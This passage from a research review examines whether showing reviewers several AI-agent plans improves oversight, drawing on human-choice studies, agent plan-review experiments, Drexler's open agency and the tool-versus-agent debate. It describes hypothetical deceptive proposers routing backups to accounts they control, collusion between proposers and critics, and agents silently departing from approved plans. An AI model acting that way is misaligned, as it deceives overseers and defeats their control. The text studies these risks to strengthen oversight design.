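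One reason may be that people stop looking beyond the options they are shown. On the undistorted pictures, 39% of the people who saw one label never chose a label they weren't shown, compared with 95% of those who saw ten labels and 90% of those with conformal lists. This may be reasonable, because a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer. But a reviewer who sees three versions of the overnight copy could conclude that the agent has covered the possibilities, and then be less likely to think of moving customers in batches.

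People also overlooked correct labels on their lists. When people shown ten labels got an undistorted picture wrong, the correct label was on their list 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people shown conformal lists. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer lists take more mental effort to search. The reviewer of a migration would have fewer options, but each would take much longer to understand than the name of an animal or a tool.

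### Comparing designs and drafts

Design research uses options that take longer to judge. In the study of paper mock-ups described earlier, Tohidi and colleagues found that people rated a household heating control lower when they had tried three versions of it than when they had tried only one. Video recordings of half the sessions showed that people who saw all three designs also made less than half as many positive comments about each. For one design, the number fell from 6.4 to 2.7, and all three drops were statistically significant. Negative comments rose for all three designs, but the increase was significant only for the lowest-rated one, from 1.9 to 5.1.

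Three of the twelve people who saw all three designs rejected one outright, while none of the 36 who saw a single design did. But those twelve people each had three chances to reject a design, so the fairer comparison is three rejections in 36 viewings against none in 36. The difference is still encouraging, since rejecting bad plans is a large part of a reviewer's job, but the numbers are very small.

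The effect may also be weaker with an AI agent. Tohidi and colleagues think people hold back criticism of a single design to avoid disappointing the person testing it, while people shown several designs can see that nobody has committed to one yet. A reviewer has less reason to spare an agent's feelings, so if politeness explains most of the effect, showing three plans might not make reviewers much more critical. The effect should remain if it occurs because people judge better when they have something to compare.

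Comparing designs may also help the people who produce them. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, asked 33 people to design a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five drafts and a final version, with the same amount of time and feedback. One group received feedback after every draft. The other made three drafts before receiving any feedback, then two more before the next round.

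The finished advertisements ran online, and those from the group that worked on several drafts at once received 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398 for the group that received feedback after every draft. Experts also rated the first group's advertisements higher, at 24.4 out of 50 compared with 21.7. The first group's drafts were more varied, but variety did not predict either the clicks or the ratings. Something else about the process may have made the difference, such as reading feedback on several drafts side by side. Eight of the 17 people who received feedback after every draft described it as negative, while none of the 16 in the first group did.

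The experiment tested how people make designs, not how they choose between someone else's. A follow-up, *Prototyping Dynamics* (Dow, Fortuna and colleagues, 2011), was closer to a review because people designed advertisements alone and then discussed them with a partner. Some made three and shared them all, while others made three and shared only the best. Sharing all three led to better final advertisements and more exploration of different ideas. Since both groups had made three designs, the benefit seems to come from sharing all of them. For an agent, this supports discussing several outlines before writing a detailed plan, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would choose better among finished plans.

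People may not notice when working with several options helps them. In *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, participants who developed several prototypes in parallel produced more successful designs but were largely unaware of the advantage. Checking which plans reviewers approved would therefore be a better way to judge whether seeing several plans helped than asking whether they liked having them.

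### Too many options

The best-known evidence against offering more choice is a supermarket experiment reported in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stand with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only about 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with about 30% at the smaller display. Psychologists use the term "choice overload" when having more options makes people less likely to choose, or less happy with their choice.

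Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. Results varied widely, with overload in some experiments and better outcomes from more options in others. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined what explained the differences and found that more options were harmful mainly when the options were complex to compare, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to decide with little effort.

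The number of options alone is weak evidence about whether a list of three plans will overload a reviewer, since even the small display in the supermarket had six jams. But the conditions that make overload more likely are common in plan review. Migration plans are hard to compare, the reviewer may never have thought about how much downtime is acceptable, and someone who delegated the work to an agent probably hoped to save effort. Uncertainty about preferences makes overload more likely, but it is also one of the main reasons for showing several plans.

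*Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority* (Ward, 2023) applies this research to AI systems that offer decision makers more courses of action. It concludes that more choice and information can raise people's confidence while making decisions harder and their outcomes worse, which is a particularly bad combination for a reviewer. Familiarity with the options reduces the harm, and complexity increases it. A database engineer who has carried out both overnight and live migrations may benefit from a comparison that would only confuse a manager who has done neither.

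### Order and decoys

The order of a list can also influence the choice. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email of new economics papers. The order of the papers was essentially arbitrary, yet readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the paper at the top. The readers included professional economists with a good reason to find the best papers, so expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. Opening a paper is a smaller commitment than approving a plan, but a reviewer who reads the first plan closely and skims the others will be influenced in the same way.

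An extra option can change which option people choose even if nobody picks the extra one. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto added a decoy to pairs of products. The decoy was clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than the other. Adding it made people more likely to choose the product that was clearly better than the decoy.

Plan A2 could easily be a decoy. On the earlier scales, the extra step of notifying the staff might raise the effort score from plan A's 2 to 2.2 and leave the outage score at 8. Plan A then beats A2, because it has the same outage and takes less effort, but plan B does not clearly beat A2, because it takes far more effort. Adding A2 to the list could therefore move reviewers from plan B to plan A. Near-duplicates would then waste the reviewer's time and also bias the choice towards whichever approach the agent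 had repeated.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that decoys worked when every feature was presented as a number, but typically not when people could taste the product or see a picture of it. A table that scores each plan for outage and effort is the kind of presentation in which decoys work best. A written description of what would happen to customers might be less vulnerable, but the experiments didn't test choices between plans.

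### Fire commanders and army staffs

Experienced people often don't compare options. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. They examined 156 decisions and found signs of a side-by-side comparison in fewer than 12%. Commanders usually recognised the kind of fire and thought of a suitable action. If they had time, they imagined carrying it out, and changed it or moved on to another if they saw a problem.

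Choosing the first option that comes to mind can work well if that option is usually good. In *Take the First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed handball players scenes from a match and asked what the player with the ball could do. The options they thought of first were generally better than those they thought of later.

A fire commander's first idea comes from decades of experience, and the commander can tell when a fire isn't behaving as expected. An agent's first plan may just be the most typical text, and a reviewer who sees only that plan may not have the experience to notice what is wrong with it. Klein also used interviews to describe how commanders decide, and did not test whether they would have done better or worse by comparing two options, which commanders rarely have time to do during a fire.

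The habit of imagining a plan step by step carries over. A database engineer who pictured the live copy running at a busy hour might notice that the old system could not handle the extra load. This check needs only one plan, and a reviewer might do it less thoroughly with three.

Armies have taken the opposite approach when there is time to plan. The US Army's field manual *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has staff officers develop several courses of action and compare them before the commander decides. Each course must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others. To be distinguishable, it must differ significantly in something important, such as its phases, use of reserves or organisation of forces. Plans A2 and D would fail this test, while plan C would pass because it moves the customers in phases.

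The manual is a set of instructions, not evidence that comparison leads to better decisions. Staff can also meet the requirement without a real comparison by presenting their favourite beside two weak alternatives, which might act as decoys. When time is short, the commander can direct the staff to develop a single course of action. Army doctrine and Klein's findings are therefore less opposed than they seem. Comparison suits decisions where there is time and a staff to work out the options, while people who have seen many similar cases can rely on recognition when they must decide fast. Most database migrations leave enough time for a comparison, but a repair during an outage may not.

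### When several plans are worth reading

Showing several plans is most likely to help when the agent's favourite is likely to be wrong for the company and the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient, while the AI has only the records. Similarly, someone reviewing a database migration might know that an important customer works through the night, and could rule out plan A for that reason without any database skills.

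The labelling experiments probably understate this benefit. The correct label for an image is the same for everyone, but the best migration plan depends partly on what the reviewer wants. Reviewers know their own priorities better than an agent does, so they may recognise a plan they prefer more easily than participants recognised a blurred object.

Finding a technical fault is a different task, and a longer list of plans may make it harder. Suppose a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on one plan has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault in it. If the chance of noticing the fault is the same in every minute, a reviewer who splits the 15 minutes equally among three plans has only a 26% chance of finding it in the plan they approve. If the reviewer instead spends two minutes choosing a plan from short summaries and the other 13 checking that plan, the chance is 55%. Neither calculation accounts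 for the possibility that comparing plans helps reveal the fault, for example if plan B includes a check that plan A lacks.

The numbers from the picture experiments shouldn't be applied to long plans. People can take in a label at a glance, and a wrong label is entirely wrong, whereas a migration plan can be sound except for one missing step. The ways lists failed seem more likely to apply to plans. People missed the right answer when it was on the list, and they did worse with a list that lacked the right answer than with no list. Both problems could be more serious with plans, which take longer to read and are harder to check.

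## How people review the plans of AI agents

A few recent studies have tested how people work with plans written by language models. Most gave people one plan to approve, edit or carry out, but one study asked them to choose between two.

### Picking the better of two plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built Planorama, a website where 126 people answered 300 mathematics and trivia questions with the help of plans. The researchers had language models write two plans for each question, and told the models to vary the strategy, the number of steps and the amount of detail. The plans were not supposed to give away the answer. Each round went like this:

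1. The person saw the question and both plans, and picked the plan they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie.
2. The program ignored this choice and assigned one of the two plans at random.
3. The person followed the assigned plan one step at a time, using a calculator or a search tool, for up to three minutes.

This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

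Nobody could try both plans for a question, because the first attempt would have revealed the answer. A plan could therefore look good just because skilled people happened to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form, the chance that a person's first answer is correct is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the person's skill and β is the difficulty of the question with that plan. The full model also uses β to predict how long a correct answer takes. Someone with a skill of 1 and a plan of difficulty 0 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and so does someone with a skill of 2 and a plan of difficulty 1. Their success rates are equal, but the easier plan helped more, because a less skilled person did just as well with it.

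The researchers then checked how often various signals pointed to the plan that had helped people more. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most people preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plan preferred by each of six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

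A reward model scores responses, usually after learning from people's preferences. Every signal was right less than 63% of the time, and people's preferences were right so close to 50% of the time that chance could explain the difference. Personal style doesn't seem to be the reason, because people did about equally well with the plan they preferred and the other one.

For AI agents, it matters more which plan works when software carries it out. People preferred the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent 55.3% of the time in mathematics and 49.0% in trivia. The reward models picked the better plan only 35% to 43% of the time, so a developer who used one to rank a short list would usually have put the weaker plan first.

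These figures may make people's judgement look worse than it was. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the less helpful plan sometimes did better in the data. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 60%. With seven attempts each, and ties counted as half, the better plan would have the higher score only about 79% of the time, so even a perfect judge would be marked right only that often. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the agent's results reached 62.7% on trivia.

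### Why people chose badly

People tended to prefer short plans. In trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question, and in mathematics they favoured plans with repetitive wording, such as "calculate x; calculate y". Such features explained about 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences but almost none of the variation in how much the plans helped, although shorter trivia plans did help more.

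Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some faults showed up only when someone tried the plan. One question was where the sport played by the Auckland Aces came from. People preferred the plan that used a single search, but the search tool returned an irrelevant page for one person who tried it. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly.

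Attractive wording also misled people. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, they preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". Five people searched for the first phrase and reached the wrong page. For one mathematics question, everybody chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the answer.

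People also preferred familiar methods that led to more wrong answers. One question asked for a basketball player's average number of three-point shots per game. Most people preferred to add up the points for all the games before dividing, but 30% of those who followed that plan answered correctly, compared with 100% of those who worked out the points per game first.

A correct plan can also be hard to carry out. In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most errors came from carrying out a valid step badly. A reviewer who checks each step of a migration plan for mistakes could still approve one that the agent is likely to carry out badly.

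Planorama tests whether people can judge between plans, but not whether having two plans helps them, because the program assigned plans at random and nobody could benefit from choosing well. Like the picture labels, the questions had one right answer, so the study provides little evidence about choices that depend on the reviewer's priorities.

### Editing a plan and supervising the work

Most coding agents let the user change a plan before approving it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed.

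The researchers divided people into four groups of about sixty. One group could edit the plans, one could supervise the execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Supervisors saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it or choose a different action.

| Task | Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | Average quality after editing | Correct outcomes with no involvement | Correct outcomes with editing and supervision |
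|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 6% | 22% |

Editing helped with the currency plan, which had put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left a transaction out unless someone split the step. But editing significantly lowered the quality of the repair plan and all three correct plans. Supervision helped most with the trip, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Averaged over all six tasks, the share of correct outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups, ranging from 47% to 56%. Being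 involved in both stages also took more mental effort.

The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% trusted the flawed ones and about 87% trusted the correct ones, averaged over the tasks, so their trust apparently didn't depend on whether a plan was flawed. Letting people edit plans or supervise the work did not make their trust more accurate, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them.

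However, the quality scores are an imperfect standard for judging trust. The credit card plan was scored as flawed, but it led to the correct outcome 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. The Japan plan almost always ended badly without supervision, even though it was scored as perfect. The currency plan's fault was that it broke a rule specific to this system, which people had learned only from a short tutorial. People's trust in the finished work is fairer evidence, and it matched the actual outcome 64% of the time.

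Nobody in the experiment saw an alternative plan. A second currency plan with the transactions in separate steps might have made the fault easier to notice. Choosing between finished plans could also be safer than editing one, because a program could check every plan before the reviewer saw it. An edit can introduce a new fault after the check.

Better editing tools may not help people produce better plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied plans, shown as diagrams, that divided a question among several specialised agents. Thirteen employees of a research lab each corrected eight plans. They used basic tools for half of them, and for the other half they could also have a model rewrite a selected part, or merge and split steps. The extra tools reduced the number of messages and some of the mental effort, but people produced slightly better plans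 without them. People also checked less carefully as sessions went on, and eventually accepted results that merely looked plausible. These findings are only suggestive because the study had few participants, all from one company.

The same researchers tested how well a language model carries out a reviewer's corrections. In one test, they instructed the model to add a missing step to mathematics plans. The revised plans led to the right answer 86% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 13% of the time when it saw just the part to be changed. A reviewer therefore needs to check the revised plan, even after finding the fault and describing it correctly.

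### When a sensible process hides an error

People run into similar trouble when they review work an agent has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Six times, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three people noticed.

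The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also differed, so the summaries may not account for all of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy list of steps might reassure reviewers more than it helps them.

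The third study combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the agent's detailed record. People judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much in such a small study. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with this display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. A comparison table for plans A, B and C could also make people more confident when they wrongly accept a plan, especially if it marked requirements as met when they weren't.

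### Rejected plans and missed commands

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than permission requests.

A rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch. A user might reject a plan because it is faulty or too ambitious, or because they have thought of a better idea. Suppose that 20 of every 100 plans contain a serious fault and users reject 39. They might have rejected all 20 faulty plans and 19 sound ones, or 39 sound plans and no faulty ones. If they rejected plans without regard to the faults, they would reject about 8 of the 20 faulty ones. Similarly, users who reject only 3% of permission requests could be making no mistakes, if those 3%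 are the only dangerous ones.

To measure how often reviewers catch faulty items, researchers have to know which items are faulty. In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

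The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often people would find a fault in a migration plan. It concerns single commands that appeared among many routine ones, whereas a plan is usually one document that the user expects to think about. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic used the result to support a change to its product. The decline over a session is still a reason not to make users choose between three plans for every small task, because they might start choosing as automatically as they approve commands.

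Length may discourage careful reading as well. Nadeem, who built a coding tool around detailed plans, recalls in *Plan mode is dead* (2026) that early users had little interest in reading them. The company added a guided tour of each plan, but this only put more text on the screen. This is one developer's recollection, but it suggests that few people would read three such plans in full.

### Confirming the work at intervals

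A reviewer can also check the work at chosen points after the agent has started. In *When Should Users Check?* (2024), Zhou, Roy and colleagues worked out where to put those checks. If each step of a ten-step task has a 90% chance of being right, the task has a 35% chance of finishing without an error. Checking every step wastes the user's time, but checking only at the end can mean searching the whole record and redoing most of the work.

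The model adds the time a check takes to the expected time for finding an error and repeating the steps that followed it. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one example, the five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. After a check on step 1, the program places the next checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, so checks are more frequent where steps are more likely to fail.

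In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these intermediate checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. The intermediate checks were preferred by 39 participants. Nearly all of the benefit came in tasks where the error occurred early, which the checks shortened by about 29%. They shortened tasks by about 2% when the error came in the middle and lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

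This is encouraging for plan review, which happens earlier than any of these checks. But the researchers measured time, not how many errors people found. The agents were simulated, and six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so people had good reason to stay alert. The model also depends on the agent being able to repeat a failed step. In a migration, an agent can copy data to the new system again, but it can't recover a customer's record after deleting the only copy.

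### What the agent does after approval

Approving a plan achieves little if the agent then does something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three recent language models write plans and then act in the usual way, choosing one action at a time. The agent could read its plan throughout but was not forced to follow it. A program counted a run as faithful if every step it could check happened in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

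The table gives the range of results across the three models:

| Test | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

Longer plans were harder for agents to follow, and the migration plans have five to seven actions even in outline. These rates are approximate, because the checking program's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.35, so even people found it hard to tell whether an agent had followed its plan. Commercial products may also make their agents follow plans more strictly.

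An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. If mirroring new writes overloads the old system, the agent should stop. But if it skipped the mirroring without telling anyone, the approved live copy would lose customers' changes. Carefully comparing three plans would protect a reviewer from this no better than reading only plan B.

The quality of the written plan was also a poor predictor of success. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the household plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between the ratings and success never exceeded 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The model gave most plans high ratings, which leaves little room for a correlation, but the result fits Planorama's finding that people and models are poor at predicting which plan will work.

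Making the software enforce the plan helped more. On the household tasks, one model succeeded 48% of the time when it could read its plan but didn't have to follow it. A program that split the task into smaller goals and assigned them one by one raised this to 84%. A program that tried several plans and kept the best result reached 92%, partly because it had more attempts, which a migration doesn't allow. A company could still use software that follows the approved steps and asks the reviewer again before departing from them.

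### One plan or several

A brief search found no experiment that tests whether reviewers detect more errors when they see several distinct agent plans instead of one. Such an experiment may exist, but the closest studies measure something else.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) compared showing people one analysis path with showing them several, but only after the agent had finished. The agent analysed data to answer questions such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Reasonable analysts could choose different methods and reach different, even opposite, answers. Each of the 48 participants did one task with a single analysis and another with either three or nine. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results.

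The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

Someone who expected an effect of 2, saw a result of 10 and then answered 6 would have a weight of (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. When someone saw several analyses, the researchers calculated the weight from the extreme result that the person had moved towards. The average weight was 0.28 lower when people saw several analyses, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the whole set of results. They also spent 138 seconds longer and found the task more demanding. Showing people nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing them three.

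Participants rarely came up with alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six suggested a specific different method or variable. This supports the idea that a reviewer who sees only the overnight copy may not think of moving customers in batches. However, one participant dealt with the disagreement by choosing the analysis closest to their existing belief, so a varied list can also help people justify what they already wanted.

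The comparison favoured showing several analyses because the single analysis was always the most extreme of the set. An agent's usual choice might be closer to the middle, so relying on it would do less harm. More importantly, every analysis was valid, so overreliance in the study meant giving too much weight to one defensible result, which is different from accepting a plan that doesn't work.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) concerns preferences rather than errors. Among the systems tested, those that showed more plans from outside their current understanding of the request went on to consider more acceptable plans, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Asking questions had little effect. This is some evidence against the earlier suggestion that one good question could often replace several plans, but it doesn't show that people would notice a fault.

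An experiment on error detection could use the migration. Database engineers would review plans in one of four groups:

| Group | What reviewers see |
|---|---|
| One plan | plan A |
| One plan with more explanation | plan A and a list of its assumptions |
| Three distinct plans | A, B and C |
| Three similar plans | A, A2 and D |

In some cases, the overnight copies would contain a planted fault, such as starting the copy before stopping the service. In others, every plan would share a fault, such as a backup that nobody has tested. The rest would have none, so that reviewers couldn't do well by rejecting everything. All groups would have the same total time in the first round, and a second round without a time limit would measure how much longer people choose to spend on three plans.

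The researchers would count the faults that reviewers found, the sound plans they wrongly rejected, and the faulty plans they approved. They would also run each approved plan on a test copy of the database, since a plan's appearance is a poor guide to how well it works. The experiment would need about 170 people per group, each reviewing one case, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if reviewers found 40% of the faults when shown one plan and 55% when shown three. The researchers could later add a group that sees one plan with an independent critic's comments.

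The group with three similar plans would separate the effect of variety from the effect of reading more. If A, A2 and D helped reviewers find faults as much as A, B and C did, there would be little reason to make the plans distinct for that purpose. Comparing A, B and C with the explained version of plan A would show whether reviewers need complete alternatives or only a clear statement of the plan's assumptions.

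## Designing the choice: who proposes, who criticises and how to refuse

In the experiment just described, one agent would write all the plans. With coding agents, one model usually drafts the plan, explains its risks and carries it out. A company could give these jobs to separate systems and leave the decisions to people.

### The open agency model

In 2023 the researcher Eric Drexler proposed such a division of work and called it an open agency. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, a single system that forms its own plans and acts on them. An open agency might handle the database migration like this:

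1. People set the goal, budget and deadline, and give them to several models as a prompt.
2. The models write different plans, most of which nobody will use.
3. Critics, which look for faults but don't write plans, compare the proposals.
4. People choose a plan with the critics' advice.
5. Other systems carry out bounded tasks, such as copying one batch, each with its own budget and time limit.
6. Monitoring systems report what happened, and people revise the plan.

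Drexler expects this to be safer because people can change the goal by changing the prompt, and a system with a small task and a deadline has little reason to gather power. He thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game. His model is meant for work that combines several skills over time, such as building a factory and probably a large migration.

The model describes roles, and Drexler says that large, highly capable AI models could fill any or all of them. A company could therefore nominally follow it while using one AI model to both write the plans and criticise them.

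One objection is that a capable proposer could hide its own aims in every plan. To keep access to the customer records, for example, it could write sensible versions of plans A, B and C that all send the backup to a storage account it controls. Choosing between them would not protect the reviewer. Drexler's answer relies on independent critics and on limits to what each system may do. He also suggests rejecting poorly explained plans, but that wouldn't help here, because the instruction to use that account could be clear. A critic would catch the problem only by knowing which accounts belong to the company.

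The critics might also collude with the proposer. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as the systems become more varied and their roles more adversarial. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that restricting communication makes it harder. The argument is more convincing for a large group than for one proposer and one critic, where only two systems have to cooperate. Some people who accept it for large groups still expect two very capable systems to collude.

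People may also fail to understand the plans. In a comment on the model, Drexler says that understanding the proposals matters more than understanding the process that produced them. A plan has to be clear enough for other systems to carry out, but he adds caveats to the claim that people will be able to read it. An engineer can follow a six-step migration plan, but might understand each step of a 500-step plan and still miss the steps' combined effect. A rehearsal on a test copy would then be more informative than a longer explanation.

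Critics of Drexler's approach argue that dividing the work doesn't remove the risk of deception. If a task needs a plan that no person could devise, some system must be capable enough to devise it, and that system may also be capable enough to mislead people about it. Drexler accepts that the parts may be very capable and relies on the structure to contain them. No one knows how well that would work with systems far more capable than their reviewers. The case for the approach is stronger for a database migration, where engineers already know the main methods.

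### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tool AI

An earlier dispute was about whether an AI that only recommends actions is safer than one that takes them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting this difference. In his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, both kinds of system first calculate which action scores highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions.

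Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. He saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because displaying a result is a separate step that doesn't maximise anything. He thought this should be the default picture of future AI, since almost all software could already work this way.

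According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tool AI was neither easy to build nor obviously the way general AI would develop. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner for harder problems can't check every plan either, so its recommendation depends partly on which plans its method finds easily. The tie-breaking rules and mode collapse described earlier are examples of this.

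Yudkowsky also doubted that a tool could explain itself. A chess computer's full reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions, which no user could check. The designer could have the program choose the explanation that gives the user the most accurate beliefs, but the program would then be choosing words for their effect on a person. If the designer's measure of accuracy were slightly wrong, the program could mislead the user and still score well.

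Plan mode in a coding agent shows what Karnofsky and Yudkowsky each got right. Karnofsky's two steps can be separated, because the agent can write a plan and wait before carrying it out. But the plan may still be dishonest or incomplete. Today's language models don't choose each sentence by calculating its effect on the reader, as the AI in Yudkowsky's argument does, but training on people's ratings can reward explanations that merely sound right.

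Tools also tend to turn into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act on their own will be more capable and valuable than systems that only advise. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay said that once a script reliably gave the right answer, they routinely let it act with as little human input as possible. Claude Code's default auto mode is a similar step. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that he had guessed experts had good reasons not to worry about AI, possibly including the difference between tools and agents. He had since concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

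### When every plan has the same flaw

Systems can fail together without colluding. Suppose that each plan is flawed with probability p. With probability c, all k plans depend on one source of error, so either all of them are flawed or none is. Otherwise their flaws are independent. The probability that every plan on the list is flawed is

cp + (1 − c)pᵏ.

With p at 0.2, this gives:

| Number of plans | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
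|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20% |

When c is 0.5, going from three plans to ten barely reduces the risk that every plan is flawed, but halving c cuts that risk almost in half for three plans. Making the plans more independent therefore helps more than adding plans. Even independent plans help only if someone can recognise a sound one. A reviewer who picks at random gets a flawed plan 20% of the time, regardless of c or the number of plans.

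Independence is hard to achieve even when the programmers never meet. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification for a simulated missile defence system. They ran every program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent, and in the worst cases eight failed together.

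Some inputs were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same ones. Even so, a later analysis by the same researchers found that a majority vote among three programs failed far less often on average than a single program. Such a vote works when every program should give the same answer, but plans A, B and C are supposed to differ.

Language models have more in common than those students did, including much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, independent models would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors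 even across companies. The 60% figure comes from questions with set answers, so it can't be used as c for migration plans, but it makes a value near 0 hard to believe.

The same problem affects critics. Suppose 20% of plans are flawed and a critic never rejects a sound one. If the critic catches 80% of the flawed plans, about 5% of the plans that pass are flawed. If it shares the proposer's blind spots for half the flaws, and so catches only 40% of the flawed plans, the share is 13%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

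Models from two different companies could both recommend plan B if they read the same outdated page, which says that the old system has spare capacity. Combining models can widen the range of plans, but catching this mistake requires measuring the system's actual load.

### Parallel candidates in software teams

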